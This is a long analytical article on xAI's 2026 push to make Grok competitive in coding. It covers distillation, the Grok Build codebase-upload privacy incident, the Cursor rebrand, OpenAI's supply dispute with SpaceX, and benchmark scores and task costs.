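In April 2026, Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI had "partly" used distillation from OpenAI's models to develop Grok. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. xAI could, for example, have an OpenAI model fix thousands of bugs, record its tool calls and answers, and train Grok to reproduce them. This is a relatively cheap way to teach Grok what OpenAI's model already does well, but imitation alone is a poor way to overtake that model.

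Musk defended the practice by saying that AI companies generally distil one another's models. It is unclear from his word "partly" how much xAI relied on OpenAI, which versions of Grok were affected, or whether the outputs included code. In its public summary, xAI names its own Grok 4.3 as a source of artificial training data and says it also uses "other models", which it doesn't identify, for purposes including coding.

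Cursor's session records may also include code and reasoning written by Claude or GPT, because its users often chose models from Anthropic or OpenAI. Training Grok on those parts would amount to distillation even if xAI never queried the other models. Cursor hasn't said whether it removed them. OpenAI cited contract violations by Musk's companies when it decided to stop supplying Cursor, a decision it later reversed.

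Musk said on SpaceX's 4 August earnings call that the company would also train Grok on essentially all the data it had ever produced, according to TMTPost's *马斯克：Grok 4.6下周发布，SpaceX全量数据将用于模型训练*. Few competitors have anything like its rocket design records, which could be valuable for engineering tasks but are probably less useful for repairing an ordinary business application.

In September, Bloomberg reported that SpaceX had discussed buying customer and operational records from failed or troubled startups. The talks were informal and might not lead to a purchase (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models*). The idea was modeled on Google's $10 million offer for the records of Spirit Airlines, which had collapsed. Those records included 100 million emails and 500 million Teams messages, so Google was offering less than two cents a message.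 Another bidder later offered more.

A failed software company's records might include bug reports and discussions of how to fix them, which would help train a coding model. Most of the material would probably be more useful for teaching an agent office work. It would also contain personal information from people who never expected a buyer to train an AI on it. Constantin says this is a particular risk in Europe, where Ireland's data protection regulator has been investigating since April 2025 whether training Grok on users' X posts was lawful.

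### Why SpaceX rents chips to its competitors

SpaceX was renting computing power to Anthropic and Google while trying to catch up with them. Google alone pays $920 million a month, according to *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026). Axios' *Scoop* reported in July that xAI had trained Grok 4.5 on the same capacity it was leasing out and might eventually have to choose between the two uses.

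Money is the obvious reason for the arrangement. SpaceX spent $15.83 billion on AI computing power in the second quarter of 2026, about six times its AI division's revenue, based on figures in *SpaceX Built an AI Business. Its Best Customers Are Grok's Competitors* (Lange, 2026). Even with its new cloud contracts, the division had an operating loss of $1.3 billion that quarter. Management claimed new computing equipment paid for itself in less than a year. If so, chips that Grok doesn't need immediately are too profitable to leave idle.

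Grok also needed fewer chips to answer users than its largest competitors did, because fewer people used it. Musk said he expected training Grok to take "maybe 10% of our compute". That figure doesn't include the chips that run Grok for customers. Ten percent of a system equivalent to a million H100s would still be equivalent to 100,000 of them.

The rental business makes it unlikely that a general shortage of chips was holding Grok back by the summer. If SpaceX had badly needed more chips for its own models, it probably would not have rented so many to the competitors it was trying to overtake. It seems to have decided that renting an extra chip to Google or Anthropic was worth more than using it for Grok. The rentals may help Claude and Gemini improve, although Anthropic and Google could have looked for computing power elsewhere.

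The situation may have been different in February, when a member of xAI's coding team told colleagues that computing power was probably the main limit. Colossus 2 was still growing then, and a company can have plenty of chips while one team waits for its share. Cursor did lack computing power, and although it had the data and a working method, it had to build Composer on someone else's base model.

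xAI tripled the size of Grok 4.5 and added Cursor's data at about the same time, so the effects of chips and data can't be separated. Composer 2 gives a cleaner comparison because its base stayed the same size, and further training on code and realistic tasks raised its CursorBench score by 25 points. That training also used a lot of computing power, about three times as much as the base if Robinson's figure is right. By the summer xAI had spare chips for such training, and Cursor supplied much of the data and experience needed to use them well.

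## The Grok Build coding tool and the rival models it offers

xAI released Grok Build, its terminal agent, as an early beta on Thursday 14 May 2026. Since 30 November the name has also covered the former Cursor editor, which still offers competitors' models.

### The terminal tool

At first, only subscribers to SuperGrok Heavy, which cost $300 a month, could use the terminal tool, Channel Dive reported. The high price probably kept the first group of testers small. On 25 May, xAI opened the tool to all SuperGrok and X Premium Plus subscribers, according to The Tech Outlook's *xAI launches an early beta of Grok Build* (2026). By July, people with free accounts could also use it, up to a limit.

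For a complicated task, the developer can start in plan mode, where the agent proposes steps before it changes anything. For example, if customers with a plus sign in their email address can't log in, the agent might propose to find the rule that checks addresses, correct it and run the tests. According to xAI's launch announcement, *Introducing Grok Build*, the user can approve the plan, comment on individual steps or rewrite it. A developer who remembers that a second file holds a copy of the rule can say so then, before a test fails. The agent then shows each edit as a diff, which marks the lines it removed and added.

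On bigger jobs, several agents can search the code at once. In xAI's example, a company's slowest requests have become even slower, so the main agent starts six subagents that each explore a different part of the codebase, such as the checkout flow, the order services or the pricing engine. Subagents can also work in separate copies of the project's files, called worktrees, so that they don't overwrite one another's edits. Using several subagents saves time but not necessarily money, because each one sends its own prompts to the model. Developers can also run the agent unattended from a script.

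The Decoder's *x.AI plays catch-up with Grok Build, its first terminal-based coding agent* found that the tool's features stayed close to what competitors already offered. Grok Build could read the instruction files and plugins developers had set up for other agents, one of its more useful features for a latecomer. Developers could therefore try it with little effort, though they could go back to Claude Code just as easily.

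Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* reported that Grok 4.5 became the tool's default model in July. The new model should have made the tool more appealing to programmers, but within days many of them were discussing what the tool did with their files.

### The uploading of whole codebases

On 12 July, four days after Grok 4.5 came out, the pseudonymous researcher cereblab published evidence that the Grok Build terminal tool was copying users' entire codebases to xAI's cloud storage (*What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, 2026).

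Every coding agent that uses a cloud model has to send it the files the agent reads. cereblab recorded Grok Build's internet traffic and found a second stream of uploads that didn't depend on what the agent had read. In the clearest test, cereblab planted a file with a unique phrase in a real project, then told Grok to reply "OK" and not to open any files. The tool uploaded the whole project anyway. cereblab rebuilt the project from the captured upload and found the phrase in it. cereblab got the same result with a second, unrelated project.

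The uploads also included the project's history in Git, which most developers use to track versions of their code. Deleted passwords can remain in that history, and CBINEWS's *Grok Build被曝上传完整代码仓库至云端，xAI紧急修复但隐私争议未消* (2026) reports that the uploaded history contained deleted keys. When the agent opened a file of passwords, it sent them to xAI unredacted (cereblab had used fake ones). One user who ran the tool in their home directory reported that it uploaded everything there, including a password manager's database and SSH keys, which give access to other computers.

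The press mostly repeated the results of a test on a 12-gigabyte project. The tool had uploaded 5.1 gigabytes to storage when cereblab stopped the test, but had sent only 192 kilobytes to the model. cereblab puts the ratio at about 27,800, while Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) puts it at 26,000. Neither ratio is a good guide to ordinary use, because cereblab had filled the project with random data to see how much the tool would upload. The tool uploaded only about 150 kilobytes from one of the real projects.

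In the same test, the uploads continued after the free account reached its usage limit and the model stopped answering, so the tool wasn't uploading the files in order to answer the user.

xAI had advertised that "nothing from your codebase transmitted to xAI servers during a session", according to The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud*. That was plainly false. Users could turn off a setting called "Improve the model", but the uploads went on regardless.

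xAI soon stopped the uploads with a switch on its own servers, so users didn't have to install an update. On Monday 13 July it stated that it never retained code from customers with zero-data-retention agreements, which are mostly businesses. It told everyone else to use a command called /privacy. cereblab tested the command and found that it controlled whether xAI kept the data, not whether the tool sent it. Musk promised that everything users had uploaded so far would be "completely and utterly deleted".

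He made that promise in a reply to Andrew Milich. CBINEWS reports that Milich and Jason Ginsberg, the two hires from Cursor, answered angry developers in public and repeated the company's assurances. They were therefore still at xAI in mid-July and speaking for the terminal tool, which makes it more likely that they helped build it.

The fault is harder to understand because two people who had led product engineering at Cursor already worked at xAI, though they may have inherited the upload feature or not known how much it collected. In the software engineering article *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, Gergely explains that Cursor indexed a codebase on the user's own computer and sent its servers only embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what each piece of code is about. He asks why nobody at xAI consulted the Cursor team.

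xAI has never properly explained why it wanted the files. Musk wrote that keeping some data helps with debugging. Gergely replies that passwords and old Git history are no use for that, but admits that the history could help to train a model. A complete copy of a project would let an engineer reproduce a failed session. It would also let xAI turn the session into a practice task for reinforcement learning. cereblab was careful to say that the tests proved transmission and storage, not training.

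cereblab had to decrypt the tool's traffic to read it, so a stranger could not simply have picked up the passwords in transit, although Gergely also complains that the tool sent them unencrypted. The passwords were exposed to xAI and to anyone who got into its storage. Axios noted that affected developers might still have to replace their passwords, since deleting a file doesn't prove that nobody had opened it. The Next Web found that no independent auditor had confirmed the deletion. The number of people affected is unknown.

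### The published code

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined the criticism on X with the comment "concerning", a word Musk often posts. The code of OpenAI's Codex harness was already public, so anyone could check it for a hidden upload feature. Musk replied a few hours later that xAI would publish its code too, and on 15 July the company released the terminal tool under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify it.

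The software developer Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, counted 844,530 lines of code in Grok Build, compared with 950,933 for Codex. xAI adapted several of the agent's tools, including some for searching and editing files, from Codex and from OpenCode, another coding agent, apparently in keeping with their licences. This supports The Decoder's impression in May that xAI had stayed close to its competitors. Willison also found remnants of the upload feature, which now appeared to be disabled. xAI published the code without its revision history, so outsiders can't see when the feature was added.

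xAI had clearly prepared the release in a hurry. Elliot Arledge, an engineer quoted by Gergely, found that the project's automatic tests would not even start, because of more than 190 errors. Once he had repaired those, 24,663 tests passed and 28 failed. The underlying program was evidently in much better condition than the published package.

Once xAI published the code, programmers could check what the tool sent, or run it with a model on their own computers and send xAI nothing. They still couldn't see what xAI had done with the files it already had. The company also turned off data retention by default for all users and said its privacy protection now went "beyond other major coding products". That claim was defensible only on retention. Axios pointed out that Anthropic had started keeping users' data for 30 days with two of its newest models, for safety work, even though some business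 customers had zero-retention agreements.

Gergely was more concerned about trust, and expected xAI to need years without another incident to regain it. He predicted that companies' security teams would not accept the tool until xAI offered very generous usage limits and prices far below those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Cursor becomes Grok Build

On 30 November xAI renamed the Cursor editor after its terminal tool. Little changed for the editor's users. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the editor kept the agent harness that had made it popular.

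The terminal tool changed more. It looks the same but now runs on Cursor's harness, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). xAI had replaced the core of its own agent about six and a half months after releasing it. Maintaining one harness takes less work than maintaining two, but the decision to keep Cursor's suggests that xAI thought it was better. Because of the switch, the code from July is probably no longer a reliable guide to what the terminal tool sends.

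xAI rewrote the editor's agent window as well, where users start agents and follow their work. The company advertised the result as "3-10x faster". AlternativeTo gives the lower figure, three times more responsive, and adds that users can switch between long conversations almost instantly. Both figures come from xAI, and nobody outside the company seems to have published timings in the few days since. In any case, a quicker window doesn't make an agent finish its task much sooner, because most of the waiting is for the model and for the tests it runs.

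Agents did much of the rewriting, according to the headline of Smith (2026), *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*. This reflects well on the editor but is weak evidence about Grok, since the editor's agents can also run on competitors' models. Smith considers verification the growing bottleneck in this way of working, because several agents can write code at once but someone still has to confirm that it works. One new feature helps by letting agents open a desktop program and see the effect of their changes. Another lets team members work with agents in the same project.

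Because of the name change, developers who call an agent from Slack or GitHub will have to write @Build instead of @Cursor from 7 December. Existing automations that use the command line or Cursor's API will keep working.

The new name ties the editor to xAI's other products, which the company had already begun to bundle in October, when it combined Grok, Cursor and X Premium in one subscription. But millions of programmers knew the Cursor name and many liked it, while Grok Build was best known for uploading people's files. The new name also suggests a tool for using Grok, which undersells an editor whose customers often came for Claude or GPT.

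### Why programmers valued the choice of models

The leading coding model changes every few months. A programmer who used Cursor could try a new model on the day it came out without learning a new tool or persuading an employer to approve another supplier. They could also use a cheap model for routine edits and an expensive one for difficult bugs, and switch if a company raised its prices or had an outage.

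In *xAI Cursor*, a commentary written before SpaceX exercised its option to buy Cursor, Auld argues that this choice of models was practically all the company had left to sell. Cursor's familiar editor had given it an early lead by letting people adopt AI gradually, but he thinks programmers no longer want that and that harnesses are becoming alike. He underrates the harness, since xAI replaced its own with Cursor's. He largely agrees with Franco Granda of PitchBook about the choice of models.

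When Cursor was independent, it had no strong reason to care which outside model a customer chose, as long as it made money on the sale. That began to change when it built its own Composer models, and ownership by xAI gives it a much stronger reason to prefer one supplier. Cursor can put Grok first in the menu, make it the default, charge less for it or spend more time fitting the harness to it. It can do all this without removing Claude, and users might never notice that Claude had become slightly worse in Cursor than in Claude Code.

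The known examples so far are mild. When Grok 4.6 came out in August, Cursor subscribers got double the usual amount of use for a week, tbreak reported. Shops promote their own brands in much the same way. There is no public evidence that xAI has made competitors' models work worse. Doing so would be risky, because customers who test several models side by side would be the most likely to notice.

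Suppliers have a different worry, because Cursor's servers handle the requests that programmers send to Claude and GPT and the answers that come back. Auld predicted that Anthropic and OpenAI would not let xAI inspect those records, and would cut Cursor off if Musk bought it. He was very nearly right about OpenAI. He noted that Anthropic had already blocked several coding tools, while OpenAI had been more relaxed about tools that didn't belong to a competing laboratory.

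### OpenAI's dispute with SpaceX

On 28 August, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the final day. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract gave OpenAI a limited period to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI chose the longest notice allowed, 76 days, so that developers could prepare. Cursor would keep existing models until then but get no new ones, including OpenAI's forthcoming Astra.

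OpenAI's main reason was that it "cannot be confident" that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service. It said Twitter, now X, had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company. It also treated Musk's testimony about distillation as an admission that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms, and said xAI's own terms are similar.

It added that more capable models brought "a new level of accountability" for how customers used them. For a partner as large as SpaceX, it normally used a custom contract to enforce its rules and ensure its models were used safely.

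OpenAI objected only to Cursor's new owner, Musk. It had worked with Cursor for nearly four years, praised its team and product, and didn't accuse it of anything. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had sued OpenAI after leaving and lost in May.

On 12 November, OpenAI extended the deadline for cutting off access without setting a new date. On 2 December, minutes after xAI announced that the editor would carry the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX in a post on X. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, quotes the statement, and Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) carries a Reuters report of the same deal.

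OpenAI said the agreement strengthened the protections around how SpaceX may use its models and their outputs, and credited "important technical progress" by the two teams, which it did not describe. This could be a system that keeps answers from OpenAI's models out of xAI's training data, which would directly address the fear of distillation. The price and length of the agreement are also secret, so it's impossible to say whether OpenAI won a real concession or mainly didn't want to lose the business.

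Cursor's users kept the OpenAI models they already had but had to wait for Astra. For three months, companies that relied on GPT in the editor did not know whether they would have to change tools.

### Models from Anthropic and Google, and open-weight models

Anthropic and Google still supply their models, which the terminal tool has also offered since the two products merged, along with several open-weight models. AlternativeTo lists the suppliers but not the specific models, and Anthropic's and Google's supply terms are not public.

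Both companies rent computing power from SpaceX, which may help explain why they didn't follow OpenAI. A quarrel over Cursor could have endangered their much more important supply of chips. The rent also gives SpaceX a reason to stay on good terms with them. But neither side's dependence is permanent, and Anthropic showed with Windsurf that it was willing to cut off a coding tool.

Open-weight models are safer from this kind of dispute. Once a developer has published a model's weights, xAI can run the model on its own computers, and the developer can't take it back. If every competitor withdrew, the editor could still offer Grok, Composer and the best open models, but many programmers would consider that a poor substitute for Claude and GPT.

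### Whether suppliers should cut off a competitor's tool

The best argument for a cutoff is the quality of the data. IDC (2026), a market research firm, pointed out in September that Cursor produces a large, concentrated stream of OpenAI's outputs, covering debugging, code review and tool use. This is close to what xAI needs to train Grok. Cursor's customers supply the tasks and pay for the answers. Without Cursor, a competitor would have to invent thousands of realistic tasks and cover the expense itself. IDC thought access to future models such as Astra would make the outputs especially valuable.

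A contract can forbid such training, but the supplier may struggle to detect it. If Grok got better at fixing a kind of bug that GPT was good at fixing, OpenAI would struggle to tell whether xAI had copied GPT's answers or trained on more bugs. The customer's record therefore matters a good deal, and xAI's record was poor.

xAI had distilled OpenAI's models before SpaceX owned Cursor, so withdrawing them from the editor would have made distillation less convenient without preventing it. Constantin explains that developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor after the cutoff by entering their own API keys, which are codes that bill usage to their own OpenAI accounts. The answers would still have appeared in software that SpaceX controlled. The cutoff would, however, have reduced the amount of data and freed OpenAI from a contract with a partner it distrusted.

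The plan would also have hurt developers who had built their routines around GPT in Cursor and had no part in the argument between Altman and Musk. OpenAI acknowledged this in August, when it called the decision "incredibly tough". Some developers would have moved to Codex, which may have made the plan more attractive to OpenAI, though it never gave that as a reason. Others would have stayed in Cursor and switched to Claude, or even Grok. OpenAI would have lost their payments, while its competitors gained customers and data.

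Competition would also suffer if each laboratory kept its models for its own coding tool. Programmers would have to change tools to change models, and a new company could not enter the market with a better editor alone. Cursor could not have grown under those conditions. But a laboratory that must supply every competitor may hesitate to release its best models at all if it expects competitors to turn them into their own products within months.

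OpenAI's December agreement suggests that it compromised by allowing access in return for tighter rules on outputs. That was probably better than the cutoff, provided that OpenAI can check whether SpaceX follows the rules. Still, the dispute showed that customers' choice of models now depends partly on how Musk gets on with the companies he is trying to overtake, which was less of a risk when Cursor was independent.

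## Whether Grok caught up: test results, prices and use

Musk predicted in March that Grok would probably pass its competitors in coding by mid-year, but he didn't say by what measure. The simplest measure is its scores on tests not run by xAI. Another is how many programmers use Grok for their work, since a company can match its competitors' scores and still have few customers. The last is what it costs to get a programming task done correctly, where a cheap model can compete with a better one.

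Grok came close on scores in July and August 2026, just after the deadline. By early December it was well behind again.

### Grok 4.3 at the deadline

On 30 June, the best general-purpose Grok on sale was Grok 4.3, released at the end of April. Its leading rivals were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, combines many results into a score called the Intelligence Index. Opus 4.8 came first in its 7 June ranking with 61.4 points, GPT-5.5 second with 60.2 and Grok 4.3 twelfth with 53.2, as reproduced in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026).

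Grok did worse in coding. MEO Advisors' *AA Coding Index* (2026) ranks GPT-5.5 first with 59.1 and Opus 4.8 third with 56.7. No Grok model was in the top 13, and the 13th scored 45.6. If Artificial Analysis ranked Grok 4.3 for coding at all, the model was at least 13.5 points behind GPT-5.5.

Grok 4.3 had made its largest gain in office work. Artificial Analysis' *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026) reported a rise of 321 Elo points over Grok 4.20 on a test of realistic work tasks. The gap between two Elo ratings predicts how often each model would win a direct comparison. Grok 4.3 was still 276 points behind GPT-5.5, so it would win only about 17% of the time.

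Grok 4.3 was cheap for its level of performance. Artificial Analysis spent $395 running the whole Intelligence Index with it, about 20% less than with Grok 4.20. That may have made it good value for easy jobs, but the low price would be little help on tasks that an agent using it couldn't finish.

Musk missed his deadline on test scores and almost certainly on use. xAI had opened its terminal tool to ordinary subscribers only five weeks before the deadline, while Codex already had 1.6 million weekly users in March.

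### Grok 4.5

xAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July. Musk called it "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost". According to Axios, xAI claimed to beat Opus 4.8 on several tests but not the newest large models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

NeuronFeed's summary of the announcement gives two of xAI's coding results. On DeepSWE, Grok 4.5 scored 62%, behind GPT-5.5 (64.3%) and Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 (66.1%). On SWE Marathon, it came first, solving 29% of the tasks, compared with 26% for Opus 4.8 and 24% for Fable 5.

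Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 scored 76 on the firm's independent Coding Agent Index, level with GPT-5.5 and just below Fable 5.

Artificial Analysis' *编程智能体基准测试* describes the three tests in the index, which count equally. In DeepSWE, the agent changes code in a repository. In Terminal-Bench, it completes jobs by typing commands, and in SWE-Atlas-QnA, it answers questions about how a codebase works. A DeepSWE task might be to fix a rule that rejects plus signs in email addresses, while a SWE-Atlas-QnA task might be to explain which file rejects them. The agent tries each task three times, and each attempt either passes or fails, so a fix that corrects only one of two faulty files fails. A score of 76 means that about 76% of attempts passed, averaged over the three tests.

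Each model ran in its own company's tool, with Grok 4.5 in the Grok Build terminal tool, GPT-5.5 in Codex and Fable 5 in Claude Code. The results therefore measure the model and tool together, which is how most customers buy them. A different tool could move a score by a few points, so the tie with GPT-5.5 may hide a small difference between the models themselves.

"Opus-class" was a fair description. Grok 4.5 scored 54 on the Intelligence Index, and Opus 4.8 scored 56. Artificial Analysis put the improvement over Grok 4.3 at 16 points, so the older model must have scored 38 on the July version of the index. It had scored 53 in June, so the firm had evidently made the index harder. On the July version, Grok 4.5 reduced xAI's gap with Opus 4.8 from 18 points to 2.

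On a test of factual knowledge, the new model answered 52% of questions correctly, up from 35% for Grok 4.3. But when it didn't have the correct answer, it gave a wrong one 54% of the time instead of declining to answer, up from 25%. As a result, wrong answers rose from 16% of all questions to about 26%. A coding agent with the same tendency might call a function that doesn't exist.

Early users had mixed but mostly good experiences. The engineer Osmani liked the model's speed because he no longer switched to another window while waiting for the agent. One community comparison put that speed at about 110 tokens per second. Gene Kim, another developer Osmani mentions, got noticeably better output on an advanced engineering task, but also a few hallucinated Python errors.

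Grok 4.5 soon lost its place near the top. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 within two days, and its strongest version, Sol, scored 59 on the Intelligence Index. The Chinese model Kimi K3 followed on 16 July with 57. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) notes that only three points separated the top three models, which puts Fable 5 at about 60. By then six models were ahead of Grok 4.5.

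### What a programming task costs

xAI charged $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens for Grok 4.5. Anthropic charged $5 and $25 for Opus 4.8. Suppose an agent reads 2 million tokens and writes 200,000 while it fixes the login bug:

- Grok 4.5: 2 × $2 + 0.2 × $6 = $5.20
- Claude Opus 4.8: 2 × $5 + 0.2 × $25 = $15

Two million input tokens is realistic because the harness resends the conversation with every call. However, xAI doubles its prices for individual prompts over 200,000 tokens, so the job could cost up to $10.40 on Grok.

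The example also assumes that both models need the same number of tokens, which is unlikely. Opus would be cheaper if it finished the job with less than about 35% of Grok's tokens. In the Artificial Analysis coding tests, Grok 4.5 used an average of 1.9 million tokens per task, compared with 6.2 million for GPT-5.5 and 7.2 million for Fable 5. The average task cost $2.49 with Grok (the firm also gives $2.59), $5.07 with GPT-5.5 and $11.80 with Fable 5.

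GPT-5.5's list prices were more than twice Grok's, but it averaged about 82 cents per million tokens in these tests, compared with $1.31 for Grok. This is probably because more of GPT-5.5's tokens were cached input, which providers sell at a large discount. Artificial Analysis attributes Grok's low total cost to both low prices and low token use, but token use clearly mattered more in the comparison with GPT-5.5.

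Grok could still be much cheaper than Opus after counting the cost of failed attempts. If Grok fixed a difficult bug in half of its attempts and Opus in three-quarters, a successful fix would take an average of two attempts with Grok, costing $10.40, and one and a third with Opus, costing $20.

But a programmer has to check each attempt. If each check costs $20 in programmer time, a successful fix costs $50.40 with Grok and $46.67 with Opus. At these success rates, Opus is cheaper per successful fix when checking costs more than $14.40 per attempt.

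The Decoder (2026) suggested that Grok 4.5 was so much cheaper than Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 that gaps in test scores might not matter much. That is right for work that automatic tests can check, but less convincing for changes that an experienced programmer has to read line by line, where tokens may be the smallest part of the cost. Artificial Analysis leaves the programmer's time out of its figures and uses pay-per-token prices, although many programmers pay for a subscription.

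By July, Grok 4.5 had caught up with GPT-5.5. It succeeded about as often in the coding tests and cost half as much.

### Grok 4.6

xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August and claimed that its intelligence was comparable to that of GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, as 9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* reported. Artificial Analysis (2026) largely agreed. Grok 4.6 scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, level with Sol and just behind Fable 5 with 62 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with 63.

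After these results, Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) wrote that Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had "muscled their way back into AI's elite ranks". But much of Grok's strength was in office work, where only Opus 5 had a higher rating. Musk's prediction in March had been about coding, and Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) noted that the model still trailed its rivals on pure coding tasks.

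In August, about three days after the release, Musk told Cursor's staff that xAI had fallen behind. He had also called Anthropic the leader in July. The August remark seems odd so soon after such good test results, though he may have been thinking of coding or customers rather than the overall score.

Later tests also made the August result look less impressive. Grok 4.6 had scored 88.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but most leading models scored about as high, so the test could hardly separate them. On the much harder Terminal-Bench 4.1, Grok 4.6 scored 17.2%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6*, a page from early December. It scored 19.8% on FrontierCode, a test of software engineering in open-source projects.

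By then, Grok 4.6 had a score of 31 on a new version of the Intelligence Index, while the median for other models in its price class was 43. Some of those models were newer than Grok 4.6. Still, the near tie in August was probably due in part to tests that had become too easy.

xAI kept Grok 4.5's list prices for Grok 4.6, but the average cost of an Intelligence Index task rose from $0.31 to $0.84. The model was still cheap next to GPT-5.6 Sol, which then cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Within four weeks OpenAI was charging $4 and $20. On the earlier example of 2 million input and 200,000 output tokens, this reduced Sol's cost from $16 to $12, still more than twice Grok's $5.20.

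### Grok 4.7

Musk predicted in August that Grok 4.7 would arrive in three to four weeks and "exceed all current models". He later set the release for 12 September, then delayed it again. A reinforcement learning penalty for long responses probably caused the delay, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026).

Such a penalty is meant to save tokens. If two attempts at the login bug both pass the tests, the shorter one earns a higher reward. But if the penalty is too large, the model may learn to stop early rather than keep looking for a second copy of the faulty rule. Grok 4.7 was stopping too soon on difficult tasks and not checking its work carefully. xAI therefore had to give up some of its advantage in token use to get better results on hard problems.

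On 14 September, a week before the release, Musk said on X that Grok 4.7 was roughly equal to Claude Opus 5.0 but not to Opus 5.1. He no longer expected it to beat everything. In the same exchange, described in IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026), he said Grok 4.9 might match OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Fable, and Grok 5 might surpass everything.

xAI emphasised cost when it released Grok 4.7 on 21 September. The model completed tasks on CursorBench for an average of $4.69, less than GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5.1, as Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reported. But xAI had compared it with versions of those models that put quality ahead of cost, and CursorBench now belonged to xAI. Grok 4.7 also easily beat Fable 5.1 on tests of legal work and chip design, though it scored below GPT-6 Astra on chip design.

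Competing models had already improved by 9 September, when Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) ranked those two models joint first on both the Intelligence Index and the Coding Agent Index.

On the new version of the Intelligence Index, Grok 4.7 scored 35, four points more than Grok 4.6. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI* breaks the result down by effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons. On low effort, Grok 4.7 matched Grok 4.6's best score of 31 at $2.92 per task instead of $4.68. On high effort, it scored 35 at $6.18 per task. The highest setting cost $7.77 and took over 24 minutes per task but didn't score higher.

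Grok 4.7 was a useful improvement, especially for customers who were satisfied with Grok 4.6. It did little to help xAI catch up with the leaders, since Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives OpenAI's model 57 points.

### Grok 4.8 and the forecast for Grok 5

Grok 4.8 was still not generally available in early December. Musk had said in mid-September that it would finish its first stage of training that week and start reinforcement learning. It reached that stage on 10 November, about seven weeks late. He said then that its scores were improving but that the current model did not impress him, EconoTimes reported.

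Musk said Grok 4.8 was "Not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece. He added that Grok 5 would surpass it. International Business Times UK reported that he expected this within two or three months, meaning January or February 2027.

Grok 4.8 has 2.5 trillion parameters, one trillion more than Grok 4.5. Musk planned to give it to some Grok Bot users in mid-November and then spend another week or two refining it. That period passed without a general release, and on 29 November Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026) listed the model as still in testing, with no public price, test result or release date.

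A teaser image on X then started a rumour that it would come out on 9 December. Schock (2026) explains in *Grok 4.8* that the date comes from one user's reading of a faint "9" in the image's corner, and that xAI had not confirmed it.

Musk's November comment was more candid than most chief executives are about a product they will soon sell, but it also makes his forecast for Grok 5 harder to believe. He expected a model that didn't exist yet to pass Opus 5.5 in two or three months, when Grok 4.8 had just entered reinforcement learning seven weeks late. Passing Opus 5.5 might still leave Grok 5 behind Anthropic, which was already selling Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

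His earlier forecasts were too optimistic. Grok 4.7 came out about two weeks later than he had predicted and didn't exceed all current models. But xAI went from 18 points behind Opus 4.8 to almost level with it in a single release, so a large jump is possible.

### Scores, prices and use in early December

In early December the best Grok on general sale was still Grok 4.7, and its strongest rivals were Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The table compares Grok's Intelligence Index scores with the best competitor score from the same or a similar version of the index. The last row uses the older GPT-6 Astra as the competitor, so the gap to the best model on sale was probably larger.

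| Grok model | Score | Leading competitor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3, at the end of June | 38 | Claude Opus 4.8: 56 | 18 |
| Grok 4.5, July | 54 | Claude Fable 5: about 60 | 6 |
| Grok 4.6, August | 61 | Claude Opus 5: 63 | 2 |
| Grok 4.7, early December | 35 | GPT-6 Astra: 57 | 22 |

Grok wasn't necessarily further behind in December, when the gap was 22 points, than in June, when it was 18, because the December version of the index contains much harder tests. The index's nine tests include the programming tests Terminal-Bench and FrontierCode, but others cover science, factual knowledge and office work, so the gap in coding alone could be smaller or larger. Still, Grok 4.7 is very unlikely to have caught up in coding while it was this far behind overall, particularly as Grok's earlier strengths were outside coding.

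Grok's list prices were still much lower than those of the best models. The next table shows what the job with 2 million input and 200,000 output tokens would cost at list prices, without caching discounts. The prices for Fable 5.2 come from Amplifying's *Coding Models Index*.

| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (July) | $1 / $6 | $3.20 |
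| Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 | $2 / $6 | $5.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (July) | $5 / $25 | $15 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $24 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | $10 / $50 | $30 |

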